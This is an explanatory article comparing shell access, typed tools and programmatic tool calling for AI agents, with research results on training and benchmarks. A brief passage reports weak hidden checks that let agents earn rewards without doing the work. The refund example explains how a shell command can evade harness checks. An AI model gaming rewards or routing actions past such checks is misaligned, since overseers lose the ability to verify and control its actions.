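# Do general shell interfaces suit language models because their training data is full of code?

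## What an agent interface is

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It cannot send an email, open a file or move money unless another program reads its output and acts on it. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it acts on a computer system through such a program, sees the result and acts again. Its interface determines which actions it can take and how it has to write them. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a Microsoft study of agents that do office work, Mak, Suresh and colleagues point out that the choice of interface affects what the agent can do, how safely a company can deploy it and what it costs to run.

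Developers mostly give an agent one of two interfaces. One is a shell, a program such as bash that runs any command typed into it. Programmers have used shells for decades, and nobody designed them for language models. The other is a fixed list of narrow tools, each of which does one defined thing, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund.

### The loop and the harness

The program around the model is the harness. It passes the model text, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. Anthropic, in *Agent Harness Design* (2026), also counts guardrails and the management of the model's input as part of it. (Anthropic makes the Claude models.)

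Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that a $40 lamp from order 1042 arrived broken. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of every tool it may use. The model outputs a request to run one of those tools, then stops. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then either makes another request or writes its reply to the customer, which ends the loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own" and describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the operations and the shape of their inputs and outputs, and the model decides when and how to call them.

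The harness also controls permissions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts, but Anthropic says the harness enforces the rules on what the model may do, regardless of what the model writes.

Armin Ronacher (2026), in *What is Codemode*, distinguishes the harness, which the developer trusts, from the execution environment, the system where the agent's commands take effect. The two are often the same computer. If they are separate, the developer can confine the execution environment to a sandbox, which has limited access to anything else, and leave the harness outside it.

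### A tool call is text

A tool call is a marked piece of model output that the harness interprets as a request to run a named function with given arguments. The call is text, like the rest of the model's output. The server that hosts the model combines the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation into one long text, with special markers between the parts. The model has been trained on many examples of this layout, so at a suitable point it produces an opening marker, the tool's name, the arguments and a closing marker. Other software finds the markers, extracts the text between them, checks it and runs the requested function. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling" because the commands travel in the same stream as the conversation.

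The layout differs from company to company. Anthropic does not publish its own, but Ronacher infers from leaked fragments that a simple argument, such as a file name, appears directly between its markers, while a list of objects is written as JSON, a plain-text notation for structured data. OpenAI documents the layout for its gpt-oss models, in which one marker announces that JSON follows. A server can use that marker to start constrained decoding, which blocks any continuation that would break the required format. Without constrained decoding, the model follows a learned convention and sometimes gets the format wrong. The harness then returns an error, and the model usually tries again.

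The model also receives a tool's results as text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a process in which the tool's output is added right after the call, and the model continues from there.

### Schemas, typed tools and catalogues

To check a call, the harness needs something to check it against. A schema is the formal description of a tool's name, its arguments and their types, usually in JSON. The shop's refund tool might have this one:

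```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order, in US dollars.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "integer"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A call fails against this schema if it gives the amount as the word "forty", omits the order number, or invents a third argument. A typed tool does one defined kind of thing and accepts only arguments of declared types, and an agent's catalogue is the fixed set of typed tools it may use. Catalogues take work to write. To cover 174 tasks at a simulated software company, Mak and colleagues had to build 60 typed tools, 54 for the company's online services and six for files. Catalogues also make requests longer, because the harness normally sends the tool descriptions with every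 request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering typed tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it. For example, a payment company that runs an MCP server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema, and any agent with access can fetch the list and call the tools. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all inputs and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also has servers report a mistake in a call's content, such as a departure date in the past, in words that the model can use to correct it.

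### One refund, written three ways

With the schema above, the model requests the customer's $40 like this:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order_id": 1042, "amount": 40}}
```

The harness receives a function name and two values with defined meanings. Before any money moves, it can compare the 40 with the price of the order, confirm that order 1042 belongs to this customer, require an employee's approval for anything above a limit, and log everything. The harness can also hold the secret key to the payment service so that the model can't access it. Anthropic describes a typed tool as a hook that lets the harness "intercept, gate, render, or audit" an action.

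An agent with a shell could send the request to the payment service itself:

```bash
curl -u $PAY_KEY: -d order_id=1042 -d amount=40 payments.internal/refunds
```

Here `curl` is a standard program for sending requests over a network, and `PAY_KEY` is the name under which the machine stores the secret key. The harness receives the line as a single string, which it can log, show to a person or refuse to run. But the order number and the amount are now only characters in that string, and the same refund could be written in many ways. The model might even write the request into a file and then run the file, in which case the command that moves the money would contain neither 1042 nor 40. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, checking the command's text serves only to catch obvious mistakes, and the real control is isolation, which means running the whole session inside a container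 or a virtual machine. Isolation limits what a command can reach, but it does not distinguish a refund of $40 from one of $4,000, so the payment service would have to check the amount.

Programmatic tool calling combines code with a catalogue. The model writes a program, but the program can act on the world only through typed tools:

```python
reply = refund(order_id=1042, amount=40)
print("refunded" if reply == "ok" else reply)
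```

In this example, `refund()` is the only function that reaches anything outside, and `print` returns text to the model. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* runs such programs, in JavaScript, in a closed runtime with no direct network access, no general file system and no way to start other programs. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* follows the same pattern in Python. When the program reaches `refund`, it pauses, and the harness receives a typed call with the same two values as before, plus a label identifying the calling program. The harness can run every check it would run on a direct call. It then returns the result, and the program continues.

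For a single refund, the program has no advantage over a direct call. OpenAI recommends direct calls by default for actions that, like a refund, change something and may need approval. A program helps when a task would otherwise take many calls. In Anthropic's example, one script looks up the expenses of 20 employees and reports only those over budget, whereas direct calls would need 20 trips through the model and put thousands of expense lines into its input. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses the same principle in its product *Code Mode* and justifies it partly by the model's familiarity with programming.

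### Notation and breadth of access

To run the bash command above, the model has to put it inside a tool call, as the argument of a tool named `bash`. Anthropic's version of that tool takes a free-text `command` and an optional flag that restarts the session. The harness therefore handles a shell-only agent as an agent with one tool, using the same loop and markers as for any other tool. The dispute between shells and typed tools is over what the argument may contain, since `refund` accepts two numbers and `bash` accepts any program.

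Some interfaces fall between those extremes. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes custom tools that take free text, whereas ordinary functions take arguments defined by a schema. Even a tool with a schema can be very broad. The Model Context Protocol specification includes a sample tool, `execute_sql`, whose schema declares two arguments, one of which can contain any database query.

Arguments about shells tend to conflate two properties, notation and breadth of access. Notation is the form in which the model writes an action, such as JSON, Python or bash. Breadth of access is the range of actions that an interface allows. The JSON call and the Python program for the refund differ in notation but have the same breadth, since each can only issue refunds. The Python program and the bash command are both code, but the shell can also delete files, install software and contact any service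 for which the machine holds a key. A typed call could have the shell's breadth too, if the tool accepted a program's name and a list of its arguments as JSON. Programmatic tool calling limits a program to the tools in its catalogue, but OpenAI lets developers include a shell among them, which would undo most of the restriction.

Mak and colleagues compared five interfaces that partly separate these properties: typed tools alone, typed tools with bash, bash alone, bash with a persistent folder for tools the agent writes for itself, and programmatic tool calling. Moving from typed tools to programmatic calling changes the notation but keeps the catalogue. Moving from programmatic calling to bash removes the limit on what the agent's code can touch, but also replaces Python with bash. If agents with shells do better, it matters which property is responsible, because familiarity is mainly a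 claim about notation.

### What "familiar" means for a model

A model becomes familiar with an interface through training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of existing text and code, including commands and scripts that people wrote for their own purposes. In post-training, it learns from examples and through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for successful behaviour. Models learn the conventions of tool calls largely in post-training. Anthropic, for instance, has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact form of Anthropic's bash and text-editing tools.

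An interface is in-distribution when it resembles what appeared often in the model's training. Parts of the same interface can be in-distribution to different degrees. No model was trained on this particular shop's refund tool, but every current model was trained on examples of JSON, function calls and refunds. A tool with oddly nested arguments may be further from the model's training, even if the model can identify the tool's purpose.

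The question is whether general shells suit language models because their training data is full of code, and whether developers should therefore prefer shells. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) raises the practical question of whether to give an agent one general-purpose tool such as bash. There are four competing views. On the familiarity view, models act best through shells and code because they saw so much of both in training, and a custom tool format works against what they know. The "bitter lesson" view, named after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that general interfaces work better in the long run because hand-built structure holds models back as they improve. Advocates of purpose-built tools hold that models, like people, work better through an interface designed for the job. On the safety view, deployers should choose an interface based on what they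 must be able to check and prevent, even if another design would get more tasks done.

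## The argument that models know shells and code from training

The best-known statement of the familiarity view is the 2025 post in which Cloudflare introduced Code Mode, its form of programmatic tool calling. Cloudflare turned the tools that MCP servers offer into a library in TypeScript (JavaScript with declared types) and asked models to write programs that use it. Agents could then handle more tools, and more complicated ones. Cloudflare suggests the reason is that models have read "an enormous amount of real-world TypeScript" in open-source projects, but have seen tool calls only in a small, contrived set of examples that their developers made for training. The markers around a tool call never occur anywhere else. The post compares having a model use tool calls to asking Shakespeare to write a play in Mandarin after a month of classes.

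Ronacher (2025), in *Your MCP Doesn't Need 30 Tools*, reached a similar position by experiment. Pexpect is an old Python library for controlling interactive command-line programs, and its main class has 36 functions. Ronacher gave the model a single tool that runs Python with pexpect already loaded and keeps its state between calls. Wrapping each function as a separate tool would have given the model 36 tools that were not in its training data. With the single tool, the model works in "a programming language that it understands very well" and with a library that was also in its training data. Claude used the tool to find the bugs in a crashing program in about 45 seconds and seven calls. It then saved the session as a script that repeated the diagnosis in under five seconds.

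Anthropic's *Building effective agents* bases its advice to tool designers on the same idea, telling them to keep a tool's format "close to what the model has seen naturally occurring in text on the internet". In its 2026 guidance on harnesses, Anthropic applies this to bash, which it says Claude knows how to use and gets better at using over time. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in late 2024 solved 49% of the real GitHub software problems in SWE-bench Verified with only bash and a text-editing tool.

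*How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash* (Schmid, 2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. Schmid rebuilt an agent harness with only two tools, bash and a viewer for images and other media, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Schmid uses "superhuman" narrowly, to mean that models can write a disposable command-line program in seconds that most developers would need much longer to assemble and check. Schmid attributes this ability to patterns the models learned from standard Unix utilities, programming languages, build systems and public source code.

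None of this is a controlled test of familiarity. Cloudflare introduces its explanation with "perhaps" and publishes no measurements. Schmid also reports that a shell-centred harness performed as well as or better than one with separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, but gives no scores. Anthropic's 49% came from a model that had a purpose-built editor as well as bash.

Some reasons to prefer code would also hold for a model that had practised code and tool calls equally. In *Tools: Code Is All You Need* (2025), written six weeks before the pexpect post, Ronacher argued that programs need fewer model calls and less input, and that a person can review a script. Ronacher had used a model to convert an entire blog from one text format to another. The model wrote one script to convert the pages and another to compare the old pages with the new ones, and Ronacher trusted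 the result because the method could be inspected.

The familiarity view also does not distinguish between three things that a model might learn at different times and in different ways: the syntax of a language, what commands do to files and processes, and, from rewards, how to finish tasks in a terminal.

### Knowing the syntax

Models learn syntax mostly in pretraining, by predicting the text of millions of programs that combine loops, quotation marks and function calls in a huge number of ways. The argument that models know a language from training is strong for TypeScript and Python, the languages in Cloudflare's and Ronacher's experiments. It is less clear for bash, because the advocates talk about code in general and don't give a figure for how much of it is shell script.

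Schmid's examples suggest that an agent may not need much bash. One renames a parameter across four files, and another finds the failing parts of a web service in compressed logs. Both are mainly Python programs that bash starts, and the second relies heavily on a database query. The third, which searches a project's history for the change that made a test unreliable, is mainly a shell script, though many of its lines run the version-control program Git. Schmid calls bash "the routing layer", which implies that the agent mostly needs to know Python and the programs that bash can start.

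A shell can also present a model with unfamiliar interfaces, because command-line tools are less uniform than a programming language. Ronacher found that these tools vary between platforms and versions, that some have no documentation, and that agents routinely fail the first time they use one. If a tool is missing from the training data and has an unusual syntax, getting an agent to use it can be very frustrating.

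### JSON is common in code

An objection to Cloudflare's explanation is that collections of code are full of JSON. Programs store their settings in it, web services exchange it, and Python and JavaScript use nearly the same brackets, colons and quoted names for their own data. A model that has learned to write code has therefore learned to write JSON, but it hasn't seen a particular schema, such as that of the shop's `refund` tool.

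Translating the tool into TypeScript doesn't remove that problem. Cloudflare's example includes a function called `fetch_agents_documentation`, and its name and purpose are as new to the model in TypeScript as they would be in JSON. Ronacher concedes that the single Python tool works "not quite as well" when the model has to write code against something entirely unknown. The model still knows Python, so it can use standard functions to list and inspect what is available, which it can't do with a fixed list of JSON tools. But this advantage comes partly from broader access, which lets the model explore.

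Santillana (2026), in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, provides some evidence on whether reading code prepares a model for JSON tool calls. The study compares two small Spanish-language models for computer security that share an architecture, a vocabulary and a set of markers for tool calls. The smaller one has 662 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and trained on about 10 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The mixture was roughly as follows:

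| Material | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Source code and technical text | 65% |
| Spanish web and encyclopedic text | 34% |
| Security records | 0.7% |
| Examples in chat format, including tool calls | 0.1% |

The code came mostly from The Stack, a large collection of source code. The model was trained on about 650 tokens of code and technical text for every token of chat or tool-call examples, which is the kind of imbalance Cloudflare describes. The larger model, with 1.1 billion parameters, was trained mostly on web and educational text, followed by a dedicated phase of about 6 billion tokens in which tool-use examples made up 30% of the data.

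Santillana gave a smaller and a larger model the beginnings of 269 examples from the tool-use training data and checked whether they produced a complete and well-formed call. The smaller model did so on 92.6% of them and the larger one on 10.0%. If models were bad at tool calls because they had seen so few of them, the smaller model should have done worse. In about three quarters of its well-formed calls, the smaller model wrote different arguments from those in the training example, so it was not just reciting. An older benchmark gave the models nearly equal scores, 0.660 and 0.650, because it could give credit whenever an answer mentioned the right tool's name.

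Santillana's explanation is that brackets, colons and short quoted names follow one another constantly in code and rarely in prose. A model trained on code therefore gives a high probability to opening a bracketed object, and a few examples are enough to link this habit to the tool-call marker. However, the smaller model also called tools when it should not have. It called one even in an example whose instructions told it not to, and it answered without a call on only 35% of general security questions that needed none. That rate fell to 9% when a question mentioned something like a shell command but asked only about a concept.

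The comparison is limited because the models differ in size, amount of training and order of training as well as in their share of code, and both are tiny by current standards. Santillana calls the pair a natural experiment. The larger model also learned to make tool calls despite the lack of code in its pretraining. After a further 3.3 hours of training on one graphics processor, it passed 54% of 166 new requests that required a tool, against 43% for the smaller model.

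Even so, the result counts against Cloudflare's version of the argument, because training on code seems to have made JSON calls easier for the smaller model, as well as programming. Cloudflare's other observation, that models struggle to choose among many complicated tools, still stands, but a model can have trouble selecting and understanding tools even if it writes JSON well.

### Writing code inside JSON

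JSON does have a real cost when a tool takes code as an argument. A JSON text value begins and ends with a double quotation mark, so every double quotation mark inside it needs a backslash in front. Every backslash needs a second backslash, and every line break has to become the two characters `\n`. This is called escaping. Here is a line of Python, followed by the same line as an argument in JSON:

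```text
print("Refunded\n")
{"code": "print(\"Refunded\\n\")"}
```

The first line contains one backslash and the second contains four. In a longer program, the model also has to distinguish two kinds of line break. A break between two lines of the program becomes `\n`, but a `\n` inside a string the program prints becomes `\\n`. If the model confuses them, the program may not run or may print the wrong thing.

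Anthropic advises developers to choose formats that don't make the model escape its code. It notes that code in Markdown, a plain-text format that sets code apart with marker lines, doesn't need the extra escaping. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is hard to say how much escaping matters in practice. Ronacher's debugging transcript shows the model's programs with escaped quotation marks and line breaks throughout. Two of the calls in it failed, but neither failure was an escaping error. In one, the model misused pexpect, a library it was supposed to know well, and in the other, the debugger took too long to quit.

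More importantly, escaping is mostly a problem for the code interfaces. The two numbers in the `refund` call need no escaping. A bash command in a JSON argument often does, and the model has to follow bash's complicated quoting rules as well as JSON's. Ronacher noticed in 2025 that Claude models sometimes had trouble passing a line break in a shell argument, even apart from JSON escaping. Schmid argued until recently that agents should avoid editing files with shell commands, partly because bad quoting could corrupt an edit, but now thinks models have become much better at it.

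Escaping is therefore a good reason to let models write code as plain text, as OpenAI's custom tools do, but not much of a reason to replace a typed tool that takes a number or a short name.

### Being rewarded for finishing tasks in terminals

Developers also train models directly in terminals, using reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Terminals suit this method because a program can often check the outcome without a human judge. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an especially simple environment built without human annotation.

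A language model first invents a task by combining a random category, difficulty level and scenario. Suppose the task is to count the error lines in each of a server's log files and save the totals in `report.csv`. The language model also writes the correct contents of the files, which the agent being trained never sees. It then defines a container, an isolated environment that holds the log files, and writes tests to check that the container is set up correctly. If the tests fail, it has up to three rounds to fix the container.

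The language model then writes a second, hidden set of tests, which in this example would open `report.csv` and compare its totals with the correct ones. The system confirms that these tests fail at the start, since otherwise an agent could succeed by doing nothing. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts the task 16 times. If every attempt fails, Gandhi and colleagues discard the task as probably faulty or impossible. This removed about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks.

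During training, the agent reads the task, then on each turn writes out its reasoning and gives one command. The harness runs the command in a shell that stays open for the whole attempt, then returns the output and whether the command succeeded. An attempt ends when the agent declares that it is finished or reaches 16 turns or the text limit. The harness then runs the hidden check inside the container. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it doesn't. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task, and the training algorithm adjusts the model according to which ones succeeded.

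Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 10.7% to 53.3% on new tasks from the same source. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a harder set written by people, it improved only from 2.2% to 3.4%. Much of what it learned may have been specific to the generated tasks, or the benchmark may have been too hard for a model of that size. Even the best model in the study got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% of the benchmark tasks it never solved.

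Larger efforts have had more success on independent tests. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model at Tencent on 15,000 terminal tasks, allowing more than 300 tool calls on each. Their first attempt at reinforcement learning used all-or-nothing rewards and never beat a version of the model trained only on examples. They then rewarded the model according to how many checks it passed. The original model scored 43.8% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which they kept separate from the training tasks. Training on examples raised the score to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 64.0%.

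*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 13,565 tasks to raise a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 29.6% on a nearly complete version of the same benchmark, without training it on examples first. A language model judged that 76.4% of the original hidden checks were too weak to enforce a correct solution, which can let an agent earn its reward without doing the work. It also judged that 10.9% of the tasks gave away the answer. The researchers had a model repair the faulty tasks.

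These gains came after pretraining, so a model's skill in a terminal does not come only from the code it has read. Developers chose to build thousands of terminal tasks. It is a separate question whether the same effort would make a different interface equally familiar.

The training also weakens Cloudflare's comparison with a month of Mandarin. The agents in T1 and Tmax reach the terminal through tool calls, so each attempt is practice in making tool calls as well as using a shell. Yang and colleagues' model went through its 15,000 tasks three times. By 2026, a model trained this way has had a lot of practice with the format Cloudflare called contrived, although most of that practice may involve only one or two tools.

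A terminal also isn't always easy for a model to use. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) is a test agent whose only tool is a live terminal session, to which it sends keystrokes. It can press arrow keys to move through a menu or type into an interactive text editor. Ivison and colleagues tried a later version and found it more brittle with small models than a simple harness that runs whole commands. This fits the familiarity view fairly well, since people publish many scripts but very few records of their keystrokes. But it also means that "models know terminals" is too broad, because how the model has to write its actions still matters.

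### Knowing what commands do

A model can write a valid command without knowing what will happen when it runs. Ronacher's example is `echo foo > /tmp/test.txt`, which prints nothing on the screen but creates a file called `test.txt`. An agent that forgets the file exists may later overwrite it or search for something it has already made. Ronacher prefers bash partly because models learn in training how a file system behaves.

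*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate a model's knowledge of shells from the effect of rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model's own output according to whether the attempt succeeded. The model reads the terminal's output but isn't trained to predict it. *ECHO* adds a second objective, predicting the terminal's actual output after each command, so the model can learn even from failed attempts.

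They then tested how well the models predicted terminal output in 2,168 recorded sessions of a different, stronger model. They measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the output that actually appeared. Training on rewards alone made the models better at finishing tasks but hardly changed their predictions. With the second objective, the cross-entropy of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on new tasks of the kind it had trained on, and from 0.39 to 0.31 on a less similar set.

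Better prediction mostly went along with better performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model solved 4.27% of tasks before training, 5.17% after training on rewards alone and 10.79% after training with both objectives. The benefit was much smaller for a model that had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations. It scored 7.64% with rewards alone and 7.87% with both, although it gained more on the researchers' own test tasks.

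The experiment also suggests that an interface's conventions are easier to learn than its effects. When the agent broke the required format, the harness returned a standard warning. The models memorised these warnings within about 60 training steps and then learned nothing more from predicting them. The output of real commands stayed informative throughout training because it depended on the files, programs and errors in each task. Predicting a warning isn't the same as following a format, so this is only indirect evidence, but it fits Santillana's finding that a model can learn a call format from relatively few examples.

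If that is right, the most valuable knowledge models gain from training is probably how files, processes and programs behave. This knowledge is useful in a shell because almost everything a shell does involves those things, but it doesn't depend on bash notation. A model that knows that deleting a folder also deletes its contents can apply that whether it writes `rm -r` or calls a typed tool named `delete_folder`. Knowledge from training would help much less with a tool whose effects were unlike anything in the training data, whether the model called it in JSON or from a shell.

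## The bitter lesson as an argument for general interfaces

Developers who prefer shells often add a second argument, the bitter lesson, which is more about how models will improve than about their existing training data. The name comes from an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

### Sutton's thesis

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The two methods are search, in which a program tries out many possibilities, and learning. The alternative is for researchers to write their own understanding of a subject into the program. This would be one of the few ways to make progress if the amount of computation were fixed. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a method that can use much more of it outperforms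 one built on researchers' knowledge.

The evidence is historical. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built models of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

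Sutton concludes from this history that researchers often build knowledge into their systems, and that doing so always helps in the short term but in the long run "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". He says the breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning. He gives three reasons for thinking that built-in knowledge inhibits progress rather than just becoming unnecessary. Time spent on one approach is lost to the other, researchers become attached to their work, and built-in knowledge complicates a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they usually do in practice.

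### From learning methods to interfaces

Sutton's essay is about how AI systems gain ability and doesn't mention tools or shells. Others have extended its argument to them, including Gregor Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, which makes software for agents that control web browsers. The company's first agents ran inside thousands of lines of code that managed the model's messages and tried to control its behaviour. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, Zunic argues that each layer of such code builds in an assumption about how the model should work, which stops the model from using what it learned in training. Zunic blames the failures of these frameworks on "incomplete" action spaces, meaning that developers list the permitted actions in advance and leave out something the agent turns out to need.

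On this argument, a developer who writes a catalogue is predicting which actions the agent's tasks will require, based on the developer's knowledge and what current models can do. Models improve as AI companies use more computation for training, but the catalogue stays the same. Eventually the model could do things for which the catalogue has no tool. A shell accepts any program, so it doesn't impose this limit.

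In a sequel, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, Zunic applies this even to small helper functions such as `click()` and `scroll()`. Browser Use gave an agent direct access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the low-level commands through which programs control the Chrome browser, plus a short file of helpers that the agent could edit. During one task, the agent needed to upload a file but had no helper for it, so it wrote one. It then tried to send a 12-megabyte file over a connection that accepts only about 10 megabytes at a time, read the error message, and switched to sending the file in pieces. The agent would have been stuck if it had been limited to a fixed set of tools with no upload tool. However, it also had Claude Code's ordinary tools for reading, editing and writing files, so this did not test whether an agent can do without purpose-built tools altogether.

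Schmid, whose two-tool harness appeared in the previous section, likewise calls working through bash "the Bitter Lesson applied to harness design". A ServiceNow study of business software also refers to the essay, and a PwC paper is named after it.

The analogy has a gap because Bash is not a learning method and does not improve with more computation. The general method is training the model, and a shell can at most avoid restricting how the model uses what it has learned. The argument therefore depends on whether catalogues restrict that use, which experiments can test.

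### SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent

The usual example involves two agents for repairing software. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez et al., 2024) argued that language models are a new kind of user and need interfaces designed for them, just as programmers benefit from good code editors. Its agent had commands for finding files and searching their contents. If a search had more than 50 results, the model was told to narrow it. The agent also had a viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and a command that replaced a range of lines, then displayed the result. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the harness discarded it and showed the model the error. Ordinary shell commands remained available.

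The researchers tested variants of this interface with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real GitHub problems:

| Interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Without a worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| Without the special search commands | 15.7% |
| Without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| With search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Without the edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain shell, with a worked example | 11.0% |
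| Plain shell, without a worked example | 7.3% |

The widely quoted advantage of 10.7 percentage points comes from comparing the full SWE-agent with a plain shell that had no worked example. The gap is 7 points when both agents have one and 9 when neither does. Custom commands clearly helped this model, and the edit command helped most. With bash alone, the model had to rewrite whole files or use `sed`, a text-replacement program that is awkward for multi-line changes. Neither method showed it the result.

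With one custom search command, the model solved fewer problems than it did with no special search command. The researchers had modelled the command on code editors for people, which step through matches one by one, and the model tended to look at every match until it used up its budget or the space in its input. A hand-built tool can therefore do harm, though here the harm came from a design that didn't suit the model, not from the model having outgrown the tool.

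In 2025 members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines whose only tool is bash. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* (Lieret and Jimenez, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with it. Scores have since risen. Vals AI's leaderboard *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), last updated on September 1, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with the same agent, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because the scores have saturated.

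This is strong evidence that a good model can repair software without special file commands. It doesn't show that removing them caused any of the improvement, because the models changed a lot between 2024 and 2026, and the 97% and the 18% come from different sets of problems. Vals AI also reports results for two models in both mini-SWE-agent and their own companies' harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with bash alone and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with bash alone and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But the bash-only runs cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long. The harnesses differ in more than their tools, and the bash-only agents may have done better partly because they worked for longer.

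The SWE-bench team warns that even mini-SWE-agent results are not necessarily comparable between versions 1 and 2. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's plain text, while version 2 uses tool calls.

### Keeping the model fixed

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They tested two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, and changed only the tools. The tasks were 93 self-contained computing problems, such as analysing a dataset, and 100 repairs from SWE-bench. Each agent attempted each task three times with each of three sets of tools: its default tools, bash plus tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool that runs Python and bash in a session that persists between calls. For the repairs, the researchers deleted the project's history so that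 the agent couldn't look up the real fix, and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished.

Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points between the tool sets, and none of the main differences was statistically significant. Costs varied more, and the table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two options, which was bash for the computing problems and the default tools for the repairs.

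| Tasks and agent | Cost with the code tool alone | Pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, Claude Code | −24.6% | 0.0 |
| Computing, Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 |
| Repairs, Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 |
| Repairs, Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 |

On repairs, Codex saved money by combining several operations in one script and printing less text for the model to read. Claude Code had to write every edit as a Python script, so it wrote 40% more text than with its default tools. Most of its extra cost came from long, unsuccessful attempts, and the cost difference fell to 4.1% on problems it solved with all three sets of tools. Bash did not always save money, and for Codex's repairs it was the most expensive option, costing 4.8% more than the default tools.

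The study has two important limits. Codex has no setting that disables its editing tool, so the researchers could only tell the model not to use it. An audit found that the model almost always obeyed, but it might have made equivalent edits by other means. More importantly, the agents could run code in every condition, so Yang, Yu and Desell tested whether file tools add anything to a shell, not how well an agent would do with a catalogue and no shell.

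### Did structure start to do harm?

Equal pass rates suggest only that special file tools stopped helping these models. Sutton makes a stronger claim, that built-in knowledge eventually inhibits progress. If the tools are merely unnecessary, a developer can keep them for other reasons, such as logging or approvals, without losing performance.

The best evidence for harm comes from Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They gave four models either bash alone or bash plus seven tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and fetching web pages. Three of the models were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, so the comparison shows how results change with model size within one family.

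| Model (parameters) | SWE-bench Verified, all tools → bash alone | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all tools → bash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 (30 billion) | 25.2% → 10.2% | 13.5% → 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 (120 billion) | 44.0% → 42.4% | 28.1% → 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 (550 billion) | 65.8% → 69.4% | 44.9% → 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128 billion) | 68.6% → 45.4% | 37.1% → 43.8% |

The Nemotron results look much like Sutton's pattern. The extra tools helped the smallest model a lot and the middle one a little, but the largest did better without them, and also cost 53% less to run that way on SWE-bench and 30% less on Terminal-Bench. Defenders of the bitter lesson can fairly say that this is what a crossover should look like, and that studies of weaker models would miss it.

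There is still little evidence of harm. Of the three gains from removing tools, only the largest Nemotron model's was statistically significant, at 3.6 points on SWE-bench, or 18 problems out of 500. The full set of tools also came with rules, such as a requirement to read a file before changing it, and with automatic checks after edits. Fan and colleagues therefore say their results measure the effect of the whole interface, so it isn't clear that the tools themselves caused the harm.

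Mistral's result also shows that performance depends heavily on the rest of the harness. Without the extra tools, the model lost 23 points on SWE-bench, and a third of its runs ended before it had edited any file. Yet the same model scored 66.4% on that benchmark in Vals AI's bash-only tests, so having only bash can't by itself explain so large a loss.

When the smallest Nemotron had only bash, it kept calling tools that were no longer available, apparently because it had learned those calls in training. Such calls ended 66% of its bash-only runs on Terminal-Bench. This complicates the familiarity view, because the interface familiar to this model was typed file tools rather than bash.

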